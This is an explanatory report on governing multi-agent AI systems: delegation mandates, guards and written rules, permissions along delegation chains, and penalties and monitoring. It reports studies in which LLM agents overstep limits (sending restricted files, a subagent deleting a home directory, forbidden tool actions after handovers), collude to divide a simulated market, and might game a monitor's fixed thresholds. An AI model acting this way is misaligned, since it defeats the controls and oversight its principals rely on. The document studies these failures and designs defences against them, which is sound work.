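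By the time of the report, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions, and the opinions were often suspiciously alike. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written without consulting the user began with the same phrase. The average similarity between two opinions in the same debate was 0.745 when agents hadn't consulted their users and 0.649 when they had first interviewed them about the topic, where 1 means identical. Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, so this comparison is rough. Longer notes about a user didn't make opinions more distinctive. The opinions may have reflected the models' usual output on a topic more than the users' views. If so, a large number of representatives would give a misleading impression of broad support.

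Of 91 users whose agents ran on the site itself and had submitted opinions, only eight ever revised an opinion. Correcting an agent's notes affected only future debates and left its old opinions in place.

### One agent each or one agent for everyone

Representatives can also serve their users poorly when they must produce a joint result. In the computing and code-merging experiments described earlier, Paliskara and colleagues found that a single coordinator acting for all users usually did better than a team with one agent per user. They also tested two settings closer to everyday representation.

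In the first, up to sixteen users shared a food order or a booking, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In the teams, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but the message had reached its context before it acted in only 47% to 67% of cases. When the message had arrived in time, the agents honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% when it hadn't. In more than half of the runs with Claude models, agents also made unfounded claims about people. That count is uncertain, because Claude Opus 5 judged the transcripts, including those of its own runs, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check its verdicts against human judgements.

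The second setting was a fully booked clinic, where each patient who called had a separate agent. To get an urgent patient seen in time, an agent had to move someone else's routine appointment to another time. When each patient gave all the important facts in one call, the Opus 5 coordinator did this for 83% of urgent patients and the team for 71%. The team's agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

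More communication didn't solve this. With four of the five models, teams whose agents couldn't message each other did at least as well as teams whose agents could, though they could still read shared notes about patients. Clearer instructions did help. When Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, act on relevant facts from any caller and book before ending the call, the team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. A coordinator without those instructions reached 84.3%.

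A sensible arrangement for the repository is therefore to keep a separate agent for each company to state its needs, and let one agent draw up the joint schedule after reading them all. Each company's agent can then check the schedule before it takes effect.

### What a mandate should contain

A mandate records what a delegate may do on someone else's behalf. Suppose company C allows C2 to give B1 its vote on whether file format changes work correctly.

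The mandate should cover only that question. Company C shouldn't let B1 vote on which features the library needs, because the companies' interests conflict there. The mandate should state whether B1 may pass the vote to another agent and how many votes it may hold in total. If B1 also speaks for C2, it needs instructions on which facts it may reveal and what to do when C2's request would leave another agent worse off. The clinic's agents handled that situation badly. A mandate to vote doesn't give B1 access to company C's files or keys, because permissions passed along with a task need their own records.

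An expiry date stops old delegations from piling up. C2's delegation to B1 might last four weeks, but it should end sooner if company B changes B1's model or instructions, since C2 chose B1 based on the old version's performance. Important new evidence should also suspend the delegation. If a security report appears the day before the vote, C2 needs a chance to reconsider, because B1 may be worse than C2 at spotting a misleading report.

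B1 should be required to report how it voted, why, and how many votes it cast. *Who won?* (2022) recommends telling voters who ended up with their vote and letting them vote directly instead, so the first report has to arrive before the count. C2 can read every report with little effort and compare B1's votes with its own tests. People probably won't check reports this way, judging by the eight Habermolt users who revised an opinion. A person's agent should therefore ask one short question before an important decision and keep the full record for anyone who wants it.

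C2 should be able to recall the mandate at any time until the count closes, without B1's agreement, and should say why. Low and colleagues distinguish between a user who has changed their mind and one whose agent made a mistake. Past decisions can stand if company C has simply changed its priorities, but if B1 has misread the file format for a month, the repository should find and reopen the merges that depended on C2's delegated vote.

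## Recording and enforcing what each agent is authorised to do

Suppose companies A, B and C vote that any change to the library's login code needs approval from all three. The vote alone changes nothing in the repository, so B2 may still have a key that lets it merge with fewer approvals. C3 may never learn about the vote. The companies need a way to turn the result into a rule that agents know about and software can apply.

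### From a vote to a rule

A vote changes a rule only if an earlier "counts as" rule, in Searle's sense, gives it that effect. An agent also needs to know what purpose such a rule serves. An agent built to get books by paying for them in an online bookshop would fail in a library, where nothing counts as a payment. *Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions* (Cunha, Hübner and de Brito, 2021) therefore proposes that an institution also record what each status is for. A new agent in the repository could then look up which messages count as approvals and what approvals achieve.

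Rules can also change after agents have acted on them. *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?* (King, Dignum and Jonker, 2016) handles this by keeping numbered versions of the rules. Suppose A1 merges a login fix on Monday with two approvals, as the rules then allow, and the companies raise the requirement on Tuesday. If they backdate the new version to Monday, A1 has broken a rule that didn't exist when it acted. King and colleagues show how to write a condition that makes a change valid only if it doesn't retroactively turn anyone into an offender. Backdating can also undo earlier decisions. If the companies retroactively remove C1's power to close votes, every vote that C1 closed is open again.

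The repository needs several kinds of rule, which differ in what happens when an agent goes against them:

| Kind of rule | Example | If an agent goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | The author of a change must fix any test it breaks within four hours | The breach occurs when the deadline passes |
| Prohibition | No agent may merge its own change without another company's approval | The breach occurs when the agent merges |
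| Permission | Reviewers may read company C's test data | There is nothing to breach, because a reviewer needn't read the data |
| Power | C2 can withdraw company C's approval of a change | The same message from B2 has no effect |
| Counts-as rule | "Approve" from a registered reviewer counts as an approval | The message doesn't count |

An obligation needs a deadline, because without one an agent can always say that it will act later. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule language in which an obligation names the agent, the goal, the deadline and a condition that must hold for the obligation to stay in force. If A1 breaks a test and somebody then removes A1's change from the library, the obligation to fix the test lapses and A1 has violated no rule.

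### Preventing a breach or responding to it

An institution can make a breach impossible, which researchers call regimentation, or leave it possible and respond afterwards. *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, 2007) compares the two using chess. In computer chess, a player can't move a rook like a bishop. With a referee, a player can make the illegal move and take the consequences, perhaps to distract the opponent. Because cheating is possible, players can also earn a reputation for honesty.

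Early electronic institutions were designed to prevent agents from breaking rules. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, note that agents could not violate norms in ISLANDER, an early tool for designing such institutions. When an institution ran, each agent communicated with the others through a program called a governor, which passed on only the messages that the protocol allowed.

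Noriega and Sierra, who had helped to develop electronic institutions, later worked with Aldewereld, Dignum and others on an extension that allows for breaches. *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, published in 2007, uses one set of formulas to detect breaches and another to specify how enforcing agents should respond. A rule can also come with repairs, which restore the system after a breach. In the repository, undoing an unapproved merge would be a repair, and taking computing hours from the company responsible would be a sanction.

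Grossi and colleagues give two reasons for leaving some breaches possible. First, prevention can make ordinary work too slow. A postal service could avoid delivering damaged parcels by having every recipient open and check them at the door, but then everyone would have to wait at home. Second, breaches can be useful. King gives the example of a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency, and adds that prevention is possible only if somebody can build the barrier.

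Responding to breaches takes more rules, as a short formula from Grossi and colleagues makes clear:

Implement(*S*) = Enforce(*S* \ Regiment(*S*))

*S* is the set of rules, and Regiment(*S*) is the subset that software makes impossible to break. Only the remaining rules need further rules about who checks for breaches and what happens after one.

A guard can stop an agent from acting but can't make it act, so prevention suits prohibitions better than obligations. Sometimes software can withhold something until the agent complies, as an online shop keeps the goods until the customer agrees to pay. For the repository, a reasonable division would be:

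| Rule | Approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No merge without a valid decision | Prevent | A program can check this, and a bad merge may corrupt accounts before anyone notices |
| No company exceeds its computing hours | Prevent | Hours are easy to count |
| Authors fix the tests they break | Respond | Software can't force an agent to find a solution |
| Reviewers read changes carefully | Respond | Recognising a careless review takes judgement |
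| No agent removes another company's code | Prevent, with an emergency exception | Somebody may have to undo a harmful change at night |

The emergency exception can itself be a rule. Two agents from different companies might together be allowed to undo a recent change, provided that all three companies review the case the next day. The guard can then allow the action without judging whether an emergency exists.

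### One rule in three forms

Take the rule that no agent may merge its own change without approval from another company's agent. The repository needs it in three forms.

1. **An instruction to the agent.** B2's instructions include: "Do not merge a change you wrote until an agent from another company has approved its current version. If nobody has, ask for a review or leave the change open."
2. **A check by a guard.** When B2 tries to merge, software looks up the author and the current version of the change. It allows the merge only if it finds a valid approval of that version by a reviewer from another company. Otherwise it refuses and tells B2 what is missing.
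3. **An entry in the authority record.** "C2, as reviewer for company C, approved version 4 of change 212 on Tuesday at 10:15, under version 7 of the rules. This permits one merge. It ends if anyone edits the change or company C withdraws the approval."

The instruction helps B2 plan, but it works only if B2 follows it. The guard works even if B2 ignores the instruction, unless B2 can reach the main copy another way. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies the old computer security principle that every access must pass a check the requesting program can't bypass. The guard should therefore hold the only key that allows merging, and no agent should be able to write an approval in another's name.

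The companies also need a history of what agents did, separate from the record of what they were allowed to do. Yan and colleagues describe a similar separation, with rules and sanctions in one store and past sanction decisions and their results in another. If the repository mixed history with permissions, somebody could mistake B2's past merge of a login change for permission to merge another.

### What the POLIS study found

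Abdullah X compared instructions and guards in the POLIS study of August 2026, which ran 5,280 episodes in five experiments. In the main experiment, a language model plans a task for an organisation called Alpha, which owns a restricted file. A specialist inside Alpha can do the task, but a specialist at another organisation, Beta, would do it better. The file may go to Beta only after approval or, in some cases, after an authorised removal of sensitive content. The planner has up to six actions, which include working on the file, delegating the task, asking for approval and refusing.

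The planner gets 10 points for using the outside specialist, or 9 with approval. The inside route starts at 10 points and drops to 8, 5 and then 2 as the researchers raise the pressure. The 96 scenarios covered six kinds of work, four levels of pressure and four types of situation. Four models each ran every scenario under each of six treatments, for a total of 384 episodes per treatment.

| Treatment | What the planner knew | What could stop it | Breaches | Tasks completed without a breach |
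|---|---|---|---|---|
| No institution | No restriction | Nothing | 46 (12.0%) | 332 (86.5%) |
| Short written rule | The restriction in brief | Nothing | 27 (7.0%) | 349 (90.9%) |
| Detailed written rule | The restriction, and that ordinary work on a file doesn't lift it | Nothing | 0 | 365 (95.1%) |
| Detailed rule with the original permission | The same, plus the file's original permission | Nothing | 7 (1.8%) | 359 (93.5%) |
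| Guard using a changeable label | That a guard checks the file's current label | The guard | 22 (5.7%) | 358 (93.2%) |
| Guard using the original authority | That a guard checks the original restriction | The guard | 0 | 367 (95.6%) |

With no institution, the breach rate rose from 0% at the lowest pressure to 20.8% at the highest, although the planner could always have asked for approval and lost only one point.

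There were no breaches under either the detailed written rule or the guard using the original authority. Under the detailed rule, the planner never tried to send the file out unlawfully. Under the guard, it tried in 51 episodes, and the guard blocked it every time. The planner kept control after a block, so it could choose another action, and it finished the task lawfully in 44 of the 51 episodes.

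The guard using a changeable label worked as designed, but the label could come to differ from the original restriction. All 22 breaches occurred in the 96 episodes designed to test this. This guard blocked at least one attempt in 32 episodes, but 8 of those still ended in a breach.

The planner received different information in the two treatments, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the software. It therefore doesn't show that written rules work better than guards in general. The seven breaches under the detailed rule with the original permission are also hard to explain, because the planner had more information there than under the detailed rule alone.

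The detailed rule was also less reliable when Abdullah X described the same tasks in three different ways, with breaches in 1.7% of episodes compared with none under the guard using the original authority. In the main experiment, the detailed rule also produced less valuable results, averaging 6.2 points against 6.8 for that guard. This difference matters less than the breaches because the scores include deductions that the researchers chose.

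DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the 22 breaches under the label-checking guard and Mistral Small 4 for the other four, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini had none. More expensive models weren't necessarily safer. In a further test using only the scenarios with the sharpest conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 committed breaches in 25% of episodes under the same guard. A company that tests a guard with one model therefore learns little about how well it will work with another.

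A separate experiment tested how agents react to a limit on a shared resource. Four agents shared 100 units of computing, and each submitted one request after seeing everyone's needs. Software capped each request at 30 units, but only some agents knew the cap. The table shows how many agents needed less than 30 units but asked for exactly 30.

| Agents' goal | Cap hidden | Cap visible | Cap visible, with an instruction to request only what they need |
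|---|---|---|---|
| Their own side's payoff | 0 of 256 | 7 of 256 | 0 of 256 |
| Everyone's total payoff | 2 of 256 | 16 of 256 | 0 of 256 |

The effect is small, but it is easy to remedy. If the repository publishes a limit of 100 hours per agent, it should add a sentence saying that the limit is not a target.

With no cap, GPT-4.1 Mini agents used the computing with almost perfect efficiency (0.997) when each pursued its own side's payoff. Efficiency fell to 0.825 when they pursued everyone's total payoff. Some of them then asked for more than their own task needed because they were thinking about the whole system's demand. Abdullah X noticed this only after the main analysis, so it needs a separate test.

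The biggest limit of the delegation experiment is that only one agent made any choices. Once the planner delegated to a capable specialist, software marked the task as complete. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when B1 misunderstands a restriction that A1 passed on, or when two agents work around a guard together. In the resource experiment, four agents made choices, but for only one round. The tasks were also artificial, and 384 episodes without a breach don't rule out rare breaches.

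### Permissions along a chain of delegation

Restrictions can get lost when agents pass work on, even if none of them means harm. In July 2026, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied such failures with 600 office tasks in which the user withheld approval for certain actions until later. For example, an agent had to draft a referral letter but not send it, although it had a tool for faxing letters.

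Across five models, a single agent took a forbidden action in 0.4% of tasks, and groups of equal agents did so in 0.7%. When supervisors divided the work among subordinates, the rate was 11.7%, rising from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. But the hierarchies also completed 97.1% of the tasks, compared with 86.1% for the groups of equals, so a designer can't simply avoid them.

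More than 70% of the lost restrictions were dropped at the first handover, when the lead agent restated the task. Further levels of the hierarchy mainly gave agents more opportunities to act on the mistake. Mixed teams did worst. Forbidden actions occurred in 24.9% of tasks when GPT-5.6 Sol led cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano workers, compared with 1.0% when every agent was Sol. Sol often left out the restriction when it passed on a task, but Sol workers, unlike Nano workers, usually avoided the forbidden action anyway.

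Xu and colleagues tested two defences. In the first, a separate agent read the user's original request and wrote a rule for each tool that allowed its use immediately, required approval first, or prohibited it. A guard then checked every action against these rules, regardless of what the agents had told one another. In the second, each agent passed a set of permissions down the chain and could narrow but not widen them.

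| Defence | Forbidden actions | Share of necessary actions blocked | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check against the original request | Fewer with every model | At most 3.5% | At most 4.5 points |
| Permissions passed down the chain | None | Up to 54.5% | Down by as much as 36.3 points |

Permissions passed down the chain blocked so much useful work because the delegating agents couldn't foresee what later steps would require and narrowed the permissions too far. The check against the original request also has a weakness, because it relies on another language model to interpret the request. In the main tests, software approved every action that the guard referred to the user, so a careful user might have stopped some of them. None of the tasks involved programming.

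Security researchers mostly favour permissions that can only become narrower as agents pass them on. An agent asked to summarise a document, for instance, shouldn't also receive permission to edit it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that the last agent in a chain may prove its identity without any link to what the user authorised. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each agent signs the permission it passes on. Before an agent acts, software follows the signatures back to the start and checks that no step widened the permission and that nobody has revoked any part of the chain.

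Suppose company C lets B1 read its test data until Friday, and B1 passes part of the job to B3. B3 can't gain permission to edit the data or keep it until Monday, and if C revokes B1's permission, B3's ends too. In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam (2026) concludes that no widely used system fully solves the problem for agents that delegate to one another. Speed doesn't seem to be the obstacle, because one method Tallam cites verifies a handover in about 0.05 milliseconds.

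For the repository, the results of Xu and colleagues suggest using signatures to show who passed on a task, and checking each important action against the company's original entry in the authority record. If company C wants B3 to have less access than B1, C can write that limit into the record, so B1 doesn't have to guess what B3 will need.

### Designing the guard

The guard should widen a permission only after an act that the rules recognise. For example, Company C's test data might become available to B3 when C's reviewer approves, or when software that C has chosen removes the customers' names. Ordinary work on the data does not widen the permission, and neither does a message from B1 that "C is fine with this". The authority record should name the people and agents who can perform each recognised act. Otherwise, the agents may argue about whether an approval was valid.

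An agent whose action is blocked should also have an authorised way to finish the job. When the guard refuses B2's merge, it can list the missing approval and the agents able to give it. If none of them responds within a day, the request can go to a person at one of the companies. The repository will need to limit repeated requests, because B2 can resubmit every second. B2 may also reasonably give up. The planner didn't complete the task in seven of the 51 blocked episodes under the original-authority guard, but an unfinished task is much better than a breach.

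Finally, the companies should count attempted breaches separately from successful ones. Under the guard using the original authority, the planner attempted a breach in 13% of episodes, which a count of successful breaches alone would have missed. If B2 starts making forty forbidden attempts per week after a change of model, company B should find out why before the guard fails to block one. The rule may also be at fault. If agents from all three companies keep trying to merge spelling corrections without a review, the companies should consider whether such corrections need a review.

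## Detecting violations and setting penalties

When a guard can't enforce a rule, such as one requiring careful reviewing, the companies need a way to find breaches and a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the rule.

### How large a penalty must be

Researchers often study this problem with the public-goods game, in which players decide how much to put into a shared pool. The earlier example about reviewing shared code has the same structure. Suppose four agents each receive ten tokens per round. Software doubles the pool and divides it equally, so each token contributed returns 0.5 tokens to every agent, including the contributor. If all four contribute everything, each ends the round with 20 tokens. An agent that keeps its ten tokens receives five fewer from the pool, so it ends the round with five more than if it had contributed.

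A fine deters such an agent if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of catching the breach, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain. Pierucci and colleagues use nearly the same condition, but also count what an agent would lose through a later suspension. If a monitor catches every breach, the fine must exceed 5 tokens. If it catches one in four, the fine must exceed 20, which is more than the ten tokens an agent receives per round.

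The agent may be unable to pay that much. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) describes a version of the game in which a leader can fine the other members, but never more than their current balance. In the example above, a lone shirker ends the round with 25 tokens and can pay a fine of 21. If all four agents shirk, each has only ten tokens, so the expected fine is at most 2.5 and an agent still gains by shirking. The fine can therefore sustain cooperation, but it can't restart it after a collapse unless agents have savings.

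Monitors also fine honest agents by mistake. If this happens with probability *q*, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *F* > *G*. With *p* at 25% and *q* at 5%, the fine must exceed 25 tokens, and honest agents lose about 1.25 tokens per round on average. If the monitor fines honest and dishonest agents equally often, no fine is large enough to deter violations.

In the earlier review example, B2 gained two-thirds of an hour by skipping an hour of review. If the companies audit one review in ten and audits always detect careless reviews, the fine must exceed about 6.7 hours to deter this.

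### Who pays, and with what

The companies could penalise B2, all copies of B2, or company B. A penalty on B2 changes its behaviour only if B2 has a record of it. A language-model agent that starts each task with an empty memory has no record of last week's fine unless somebody puts it in the instructions. Penalising every copy stops company B from giving the work to a copy that hasn't been penalised, but the institution must be able to identify the copies.

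Penalising company B is usually the best option. The company will still exist next week, it has 300 hours it can forfeit, and it can change B2's instructions. It may also have less reason to shirk than B2. In the review example, an hour of review returns a third of an hour to each of the nine agents, so B2 gets back less than it spends, but company B's three agents together get back the full hour. If the company instructs its agents to maximise their combined total, they gain nothing by skipping the review.

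Several things can count as a penalty:

| Penalty | How it works in the repository | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lost budget | Company B loses 10 of its weekly hours | The company may treat the fine as the price of breaking the rule |
| Lost access | B2 can't approve changes for a week | Company B can use another agent unless the ban covers the company |
| Bond | Company B deposits 50 hours in advance and loses some after a breach | The deposit ties up hours that honest companies could use |
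| Retraining | Company B trains the agent to avoid the breach | The company may have wanted the breach, or may rent a model that it can't train |

A bond works even when an agent or company can't pay a penalty, because the institution already holds the money or hours. Retraining corrects an agent's behaviour more than it deters violations. Pierucci and colleagues suggest using an institution's records of breaches, penalties and recoveries to train a model either to imitate agents that followed the rules or to maximise profit after penalties, but they haven't tested either method.

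Yan and colleagues describe an enforcement process with five components. The first detects an action that a rule covers, the second decides whether it was a breach and what should follow, and the third applies the penalty. The fourth checks whether the agent's later behaviour improved, and the fifth revises the rules if it didn't. The penalty can also depend on circumstances. In one of their examples, an agent that misses a deadline receives a fine unless it is dealing with an emergency.

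### Ostrom's principles for shared resources

Ostrom found that long-lasting institutions for shared resources rarely relied on large fines alone. Pitt and colleagues list the eight principles that she drew from successful cases, which would apply to the repository roughly as follows:

| Principle | In the repository |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Only the three companies' registered agents may use the 900 hours |
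| Rules that suit local conditions | The division of hours changes when release tests need more |
| People affected by the rules help to change them | Each company has a say in the review rules |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | All three companies appoint the auditors |
| Graduated sanctions | A warning comes before a fine, and a fine before a suspension |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Company C can challenge a fine within a day |
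| Outside authorities respect the institution | Managers at the companies don't overrule individual penalties |
| Smaller institutions within larger ones | Each company manages its own share of the hours |

Communication can help even without penalties. Ostrom's 2009 Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, reports laboratory experiments in which isolated, anonymous people took too much from a shared resource but took less when they could talk to each other.

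In Pitt and colleagues' logical version of the first six principles, an agent has the power to request resources only if it is a member, hasn't already made a request in that round and isn't under a sanction. Each offence the monitor reports adds one to the agent's count. The head of the institution may then impose a sanction at the level matching that count, and the agent may appeal.

Pitt and colleagues tested the rules with 100 members and 20 outsiders sharing a pool that refilled at varying rates. In the main test of penalties, half the members were willing to take up to 20% more than their share, and 5% of members took the wrong amount by accident. Under graduated sanctions, an agent lost the power to request resources for 5 rounds after its first offence, 10 after its second and 15 after its third, and was expelled after its fourth.

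| Rules in force | Resources that agents obtained, in thousands of units |
|---|---|
| Boundaries, rules for dividing the pool and votes on those rules | 765 |
| The same, plus monitoring and expulsion after the first reported offence | 1,000 |
| The same, with graduated sanctions | 1,537 |
| The same, with appeals | 1,581 |

Without monitoring, four-fifths of the institutions used up their resource before round 140. Immediate expulsion protected the resource but removed far more than 50 members, many of whom had only made a mistake. Graduated sanctions kept more members, and appeals kept more still. A few institutions with appeals ran out of resources early because deliberate offenders sometimes won their appeals.

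Monitoring had a price too, since each check of a member used 50 units from the pool. In a separate test without accidental breaches or graduated sanctions, the best amount of monitoring depended on how honest the members were:

| Members | No monitoring | Checking 1% of members per round | Checking 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All follow the rules | 1,987 | 1,829 | 405 |
| Half take too much | 606 | 734 | 1,306 |

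When members were honest, frequent checks used up the pool in every trial. The repository could begin with a moderate number of audits and adjust that number as evidence comes in, although a company that knows this may behave well only until audits become rare.

The simulation can't show whether sanctions will work on language-model agents. Pitt and colleagues programmed their agents so that sanctions could make them more compliant, and a language model may not react that way.

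### Publishing the penalties as a graph

In the Institutional AI framework of Pierucci and colleagues, a governance graph sets out in advance what can happen to an agent after a breach. Its points are the states an agent can be in, such as "active" or "suspended", and its arrows are the permitted moves between them. The researchers tested such a graph in a companion study from January 2026.

| State | In the simulated market | A version for the repository |
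|---|---|---|
| Active | Normal trading | Normal work |
| Warning | A public notice with no fine | A notice after an audit finds a careless review |
| Fined | Loss of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200 | Loss of 10, 20 or 30 hours |
| Suspended | No production for a fixed time, such as five rounds | No approvals for a week |
| Credited | A short stage on the way back from a fine | A lower fine after two clean weeks |

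Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm can return to normal after a period of good behaviour, or earn a credit that lowers its fine. An agent that expects to remain under penalty whatever it does has little reason to improve and some reason to hide its next breach.

A program called the Oracle checks public data for signs of a breach, using fixed thresholds and no language model. Another program, the Controller, can make only the moves that the published graph allows, and it records each one with the evidence. Anyone who objects to a fine can therefore check the evidence and the rule. The graph in the study had only five states, because every extra state or setting could give agents another loophole.

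### Fines in a simulated market

Pierucci and colleagues tested the graph on a Cournot market, an economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Two agents each ran a firm that could make two products. They couldn't talk to each other, but they saw past prices, quantities and profits and kept notes between rounds. In an earlier experiment that the study replicated, agents had learned to divide such a market, with each firm making only one product.

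In that earlier experiment, firms could earn more by dividing the market than by competing. The price of each product was 100 − *Q*/2 dollars, where *Q* was the total quantity. Suppose each firm has one product that costs it $40 per unit and another that costs it $50, and its rival has the opposite costs. If they compete, each firm does best, given what its rival makes, by making about 47 units of its lower-cost product and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 per round. If each firm makes only its lower-cost product, it does best by making 60 units and selling them for $70 each. It then earns $1,800 per round, but customers pay more and get 60 units of each product instead of about 73.

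Each firm therefore gains about $356 per round from dividing the market. A fine of 35% of $1,800, or $630, deters a firm that expects to be fined in at least 57% of such rounds. If the fine is the full $1,800, an expected rate of about 20% is enough.

The study compared three regimes, with 90 runs of each. The runs covered three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and the three pairings of different models. Collusion scores ranged from 0 to 4 and measured how much more specialised and concentrated the market was than it would be under competition.

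| Regime | Average collusion score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rule against collusion | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Governance graph | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The graph lowered the average score for all three models and all three pairings. The written prohibition had no reliable effect. The score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini.

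The graph worked more through frequent penalties than through the threat of them. Across its 90 runs, it issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs had no warning or penalty. On average, the first warning or penalty took effect after about five rounds.

The result is strong evidence that the whole package worked in this market, but it doesn't show how much the fines contributed. Every round, firms under the graph also received a notice that listed what the Oracle was monitoring and advised them to diversify their products. Testing the same notices without fines would separate the two effects.

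The Oracle also monitored concentration and specialisation, the same features that determined the collusion score. A firm could learn to produce just enough of its second product to stay below the thresholds. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds, and that a market with two firms leaves out much of real competition.

### When agents must punish one another

The Controller charged nothing for imposing a fine, but punishing somebody usually takes time or other resources. If B2 spends two hours proving that A3's reviews are careless, all three companies benefit, but B2 loses the time. Each agent would therefore prefer that another agent do the work.

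*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) cites experiments in which people sustained cooperation by punishing each other, and chose to join groups that allowed it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted one of these experiments for language models. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, they chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't, then decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute. Members of the first group received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or use on each other. Each token used on another member either raised that member's payoff by one or lowered it by three.

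| Participants | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share of choices for the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the original experiment | 18.3 | 92.9% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The o1 and o3 models, which reason at length before answering, generally contributed less than the others. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) gives contribution rates of 27–63% for reasoning models and 69–94% for traditional ones. o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions.

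Sanctions could easily have made free-riding unprofitable. If all seven agents joined the same group, an agent gained about 15 tokens by withholding 20. The other members could have taken away 18 by using six punishment tokens between them. But the models rewarded more often than they punished, and o1-mini mostly stayed out of the group that allowed punishment.

Fines may still work on reasoning models. One of o1-mini's explanations for contributing nothing noted that its group had no way to enforce cooperation. An agent that calculates like this may well respond to a fine it can't avoid. The experiment is a much better argument against letting agents opt out of enforcement, or relying on them to pay for it, than against fines themselves. The evidence is also limited, because the models are from 2024 and early 2025 and two of the five reasoning versions had only one run each.

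Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that the option to punish lowered contributions among the agents tested. Groups of four agents played ten rounds of the public-goods game, with 20 tokens each per round and a return of 0.4 per token. In one version, they could also spend a token to remove three from another member. This option had raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens among people in earlier experiments, but it lowered contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens among agents running on Qwen 2.5, depending on the size of the model.

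At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more also received more punishment. People sometimes punish high contributors in revenge for earlier punishment, but Teo found almost no sign of revenge among the agents. The largest model tended to punish low contributors, as an enforcer should, yet its groups contributed no more than they did without punishment. Replacing the word "punishment" with "fee", "deduction" or "points" made no consistent difference.

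Even well-aimed punishment might have had little effect, because the agents adapted poorly during the game. In the version without punishment, people's contributions fell as they learned what others were doing, while the agents' contributions mostly stayed level or rose. The models were small and all from one family, and Teo's software counted unreadable answers as decisions not to punish. Newer agents may do better, but before relying on penalties, each company should check that its agents change their behaviour after receiving one.

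These results support having a program set the repository's fines from a published schedule. Agents can still report suspected breaches, and a small reward for each confirmed report would compensate them for their time. The program's operator could take a bribe, so the companies will also need to monitor the operator.

### When a written rule is enough

The market results seem to contradict the POLIS study, in which a detailed written rule prevented every breach in 384 episodes without a fine or a guard. The tasks differed in several ways that probably matter:

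| | POLIS task | Cournot market |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from breaking the rule | At most 1 point out of 10 | About $356 per round, a quarter more than competing earns |
| The breach | Sending a restricted file to another organisation | Specialising too much over many rounds |
| Lawful alternative | Ask for approval and earn 9 points | Compete and earn less |
| Length of the task | Up to six actions | Repeated rounds, with notes on what had been profitable |

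The most obvious difference is in the incentives. The POLIS planner could obey the rule at a loss of one point, but a firm in the market had no lawful way to recover the profit it gave up. Abdullah X also found that under a short written rule, breaches still rose by about four percentage points with each step down in the value of the lawful route inside the organisation, compared with 6.5 without a rule.

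The breach was also clearer in the POLIS task, because the file either went to the other organisation or it didn't, and the detailed rule made it clear that an edited file still counted. In the market, even honest firms make more of their cheaper product, so a firm can't easily tell when ordinary specialisation becomes illegal. The prohibition also included the instruction to "maximise YOUR firm's profit based on market conditions", which repeated the goal that made collusion attractive.

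The POLIS rule gave the planner an alternative, which was to use the inside route if there was one and otherwise to request approval or an authorised removal of sensitive content. The only alternative in the market rule was independent competition, and the rule didn't specify what that would look like in a particular round.

The studies also used different models, so they can't show which of these differences mattered most. The true breach rate under the POLIS rule could still be as high as about 1%, which would be too high for a rule that protects customers' accounts.

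The repository rule "do not send company C's test data outside the repository" resembles the POLIS rule. Breaking it takes a single clear action, and an agent that needs outside help can ask for permission. A written rule may prevent most attempts, and a guard could stop the rest.

A rule against trading approvals is more like the market rule. Suppose A's agents approve B's changes without reading them, and B's agents do the same for A. Both companies save hours every week, and no single approval proves that they have a deal. Their agents also run on the same model, so they would often agree even without a deal, and a monitor that checked only for agreement would fine innocent companies.

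A better test is to show A's agents the same faulty changes, sometimes under company B's name and sometimes under company C's. Shared blind spots would affect both versions equally. If A's agents approve the faulty changes much more often under B's name, the companies have good evidence of favouritism and can start with a warning.

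## Keeping the enforcers accountable

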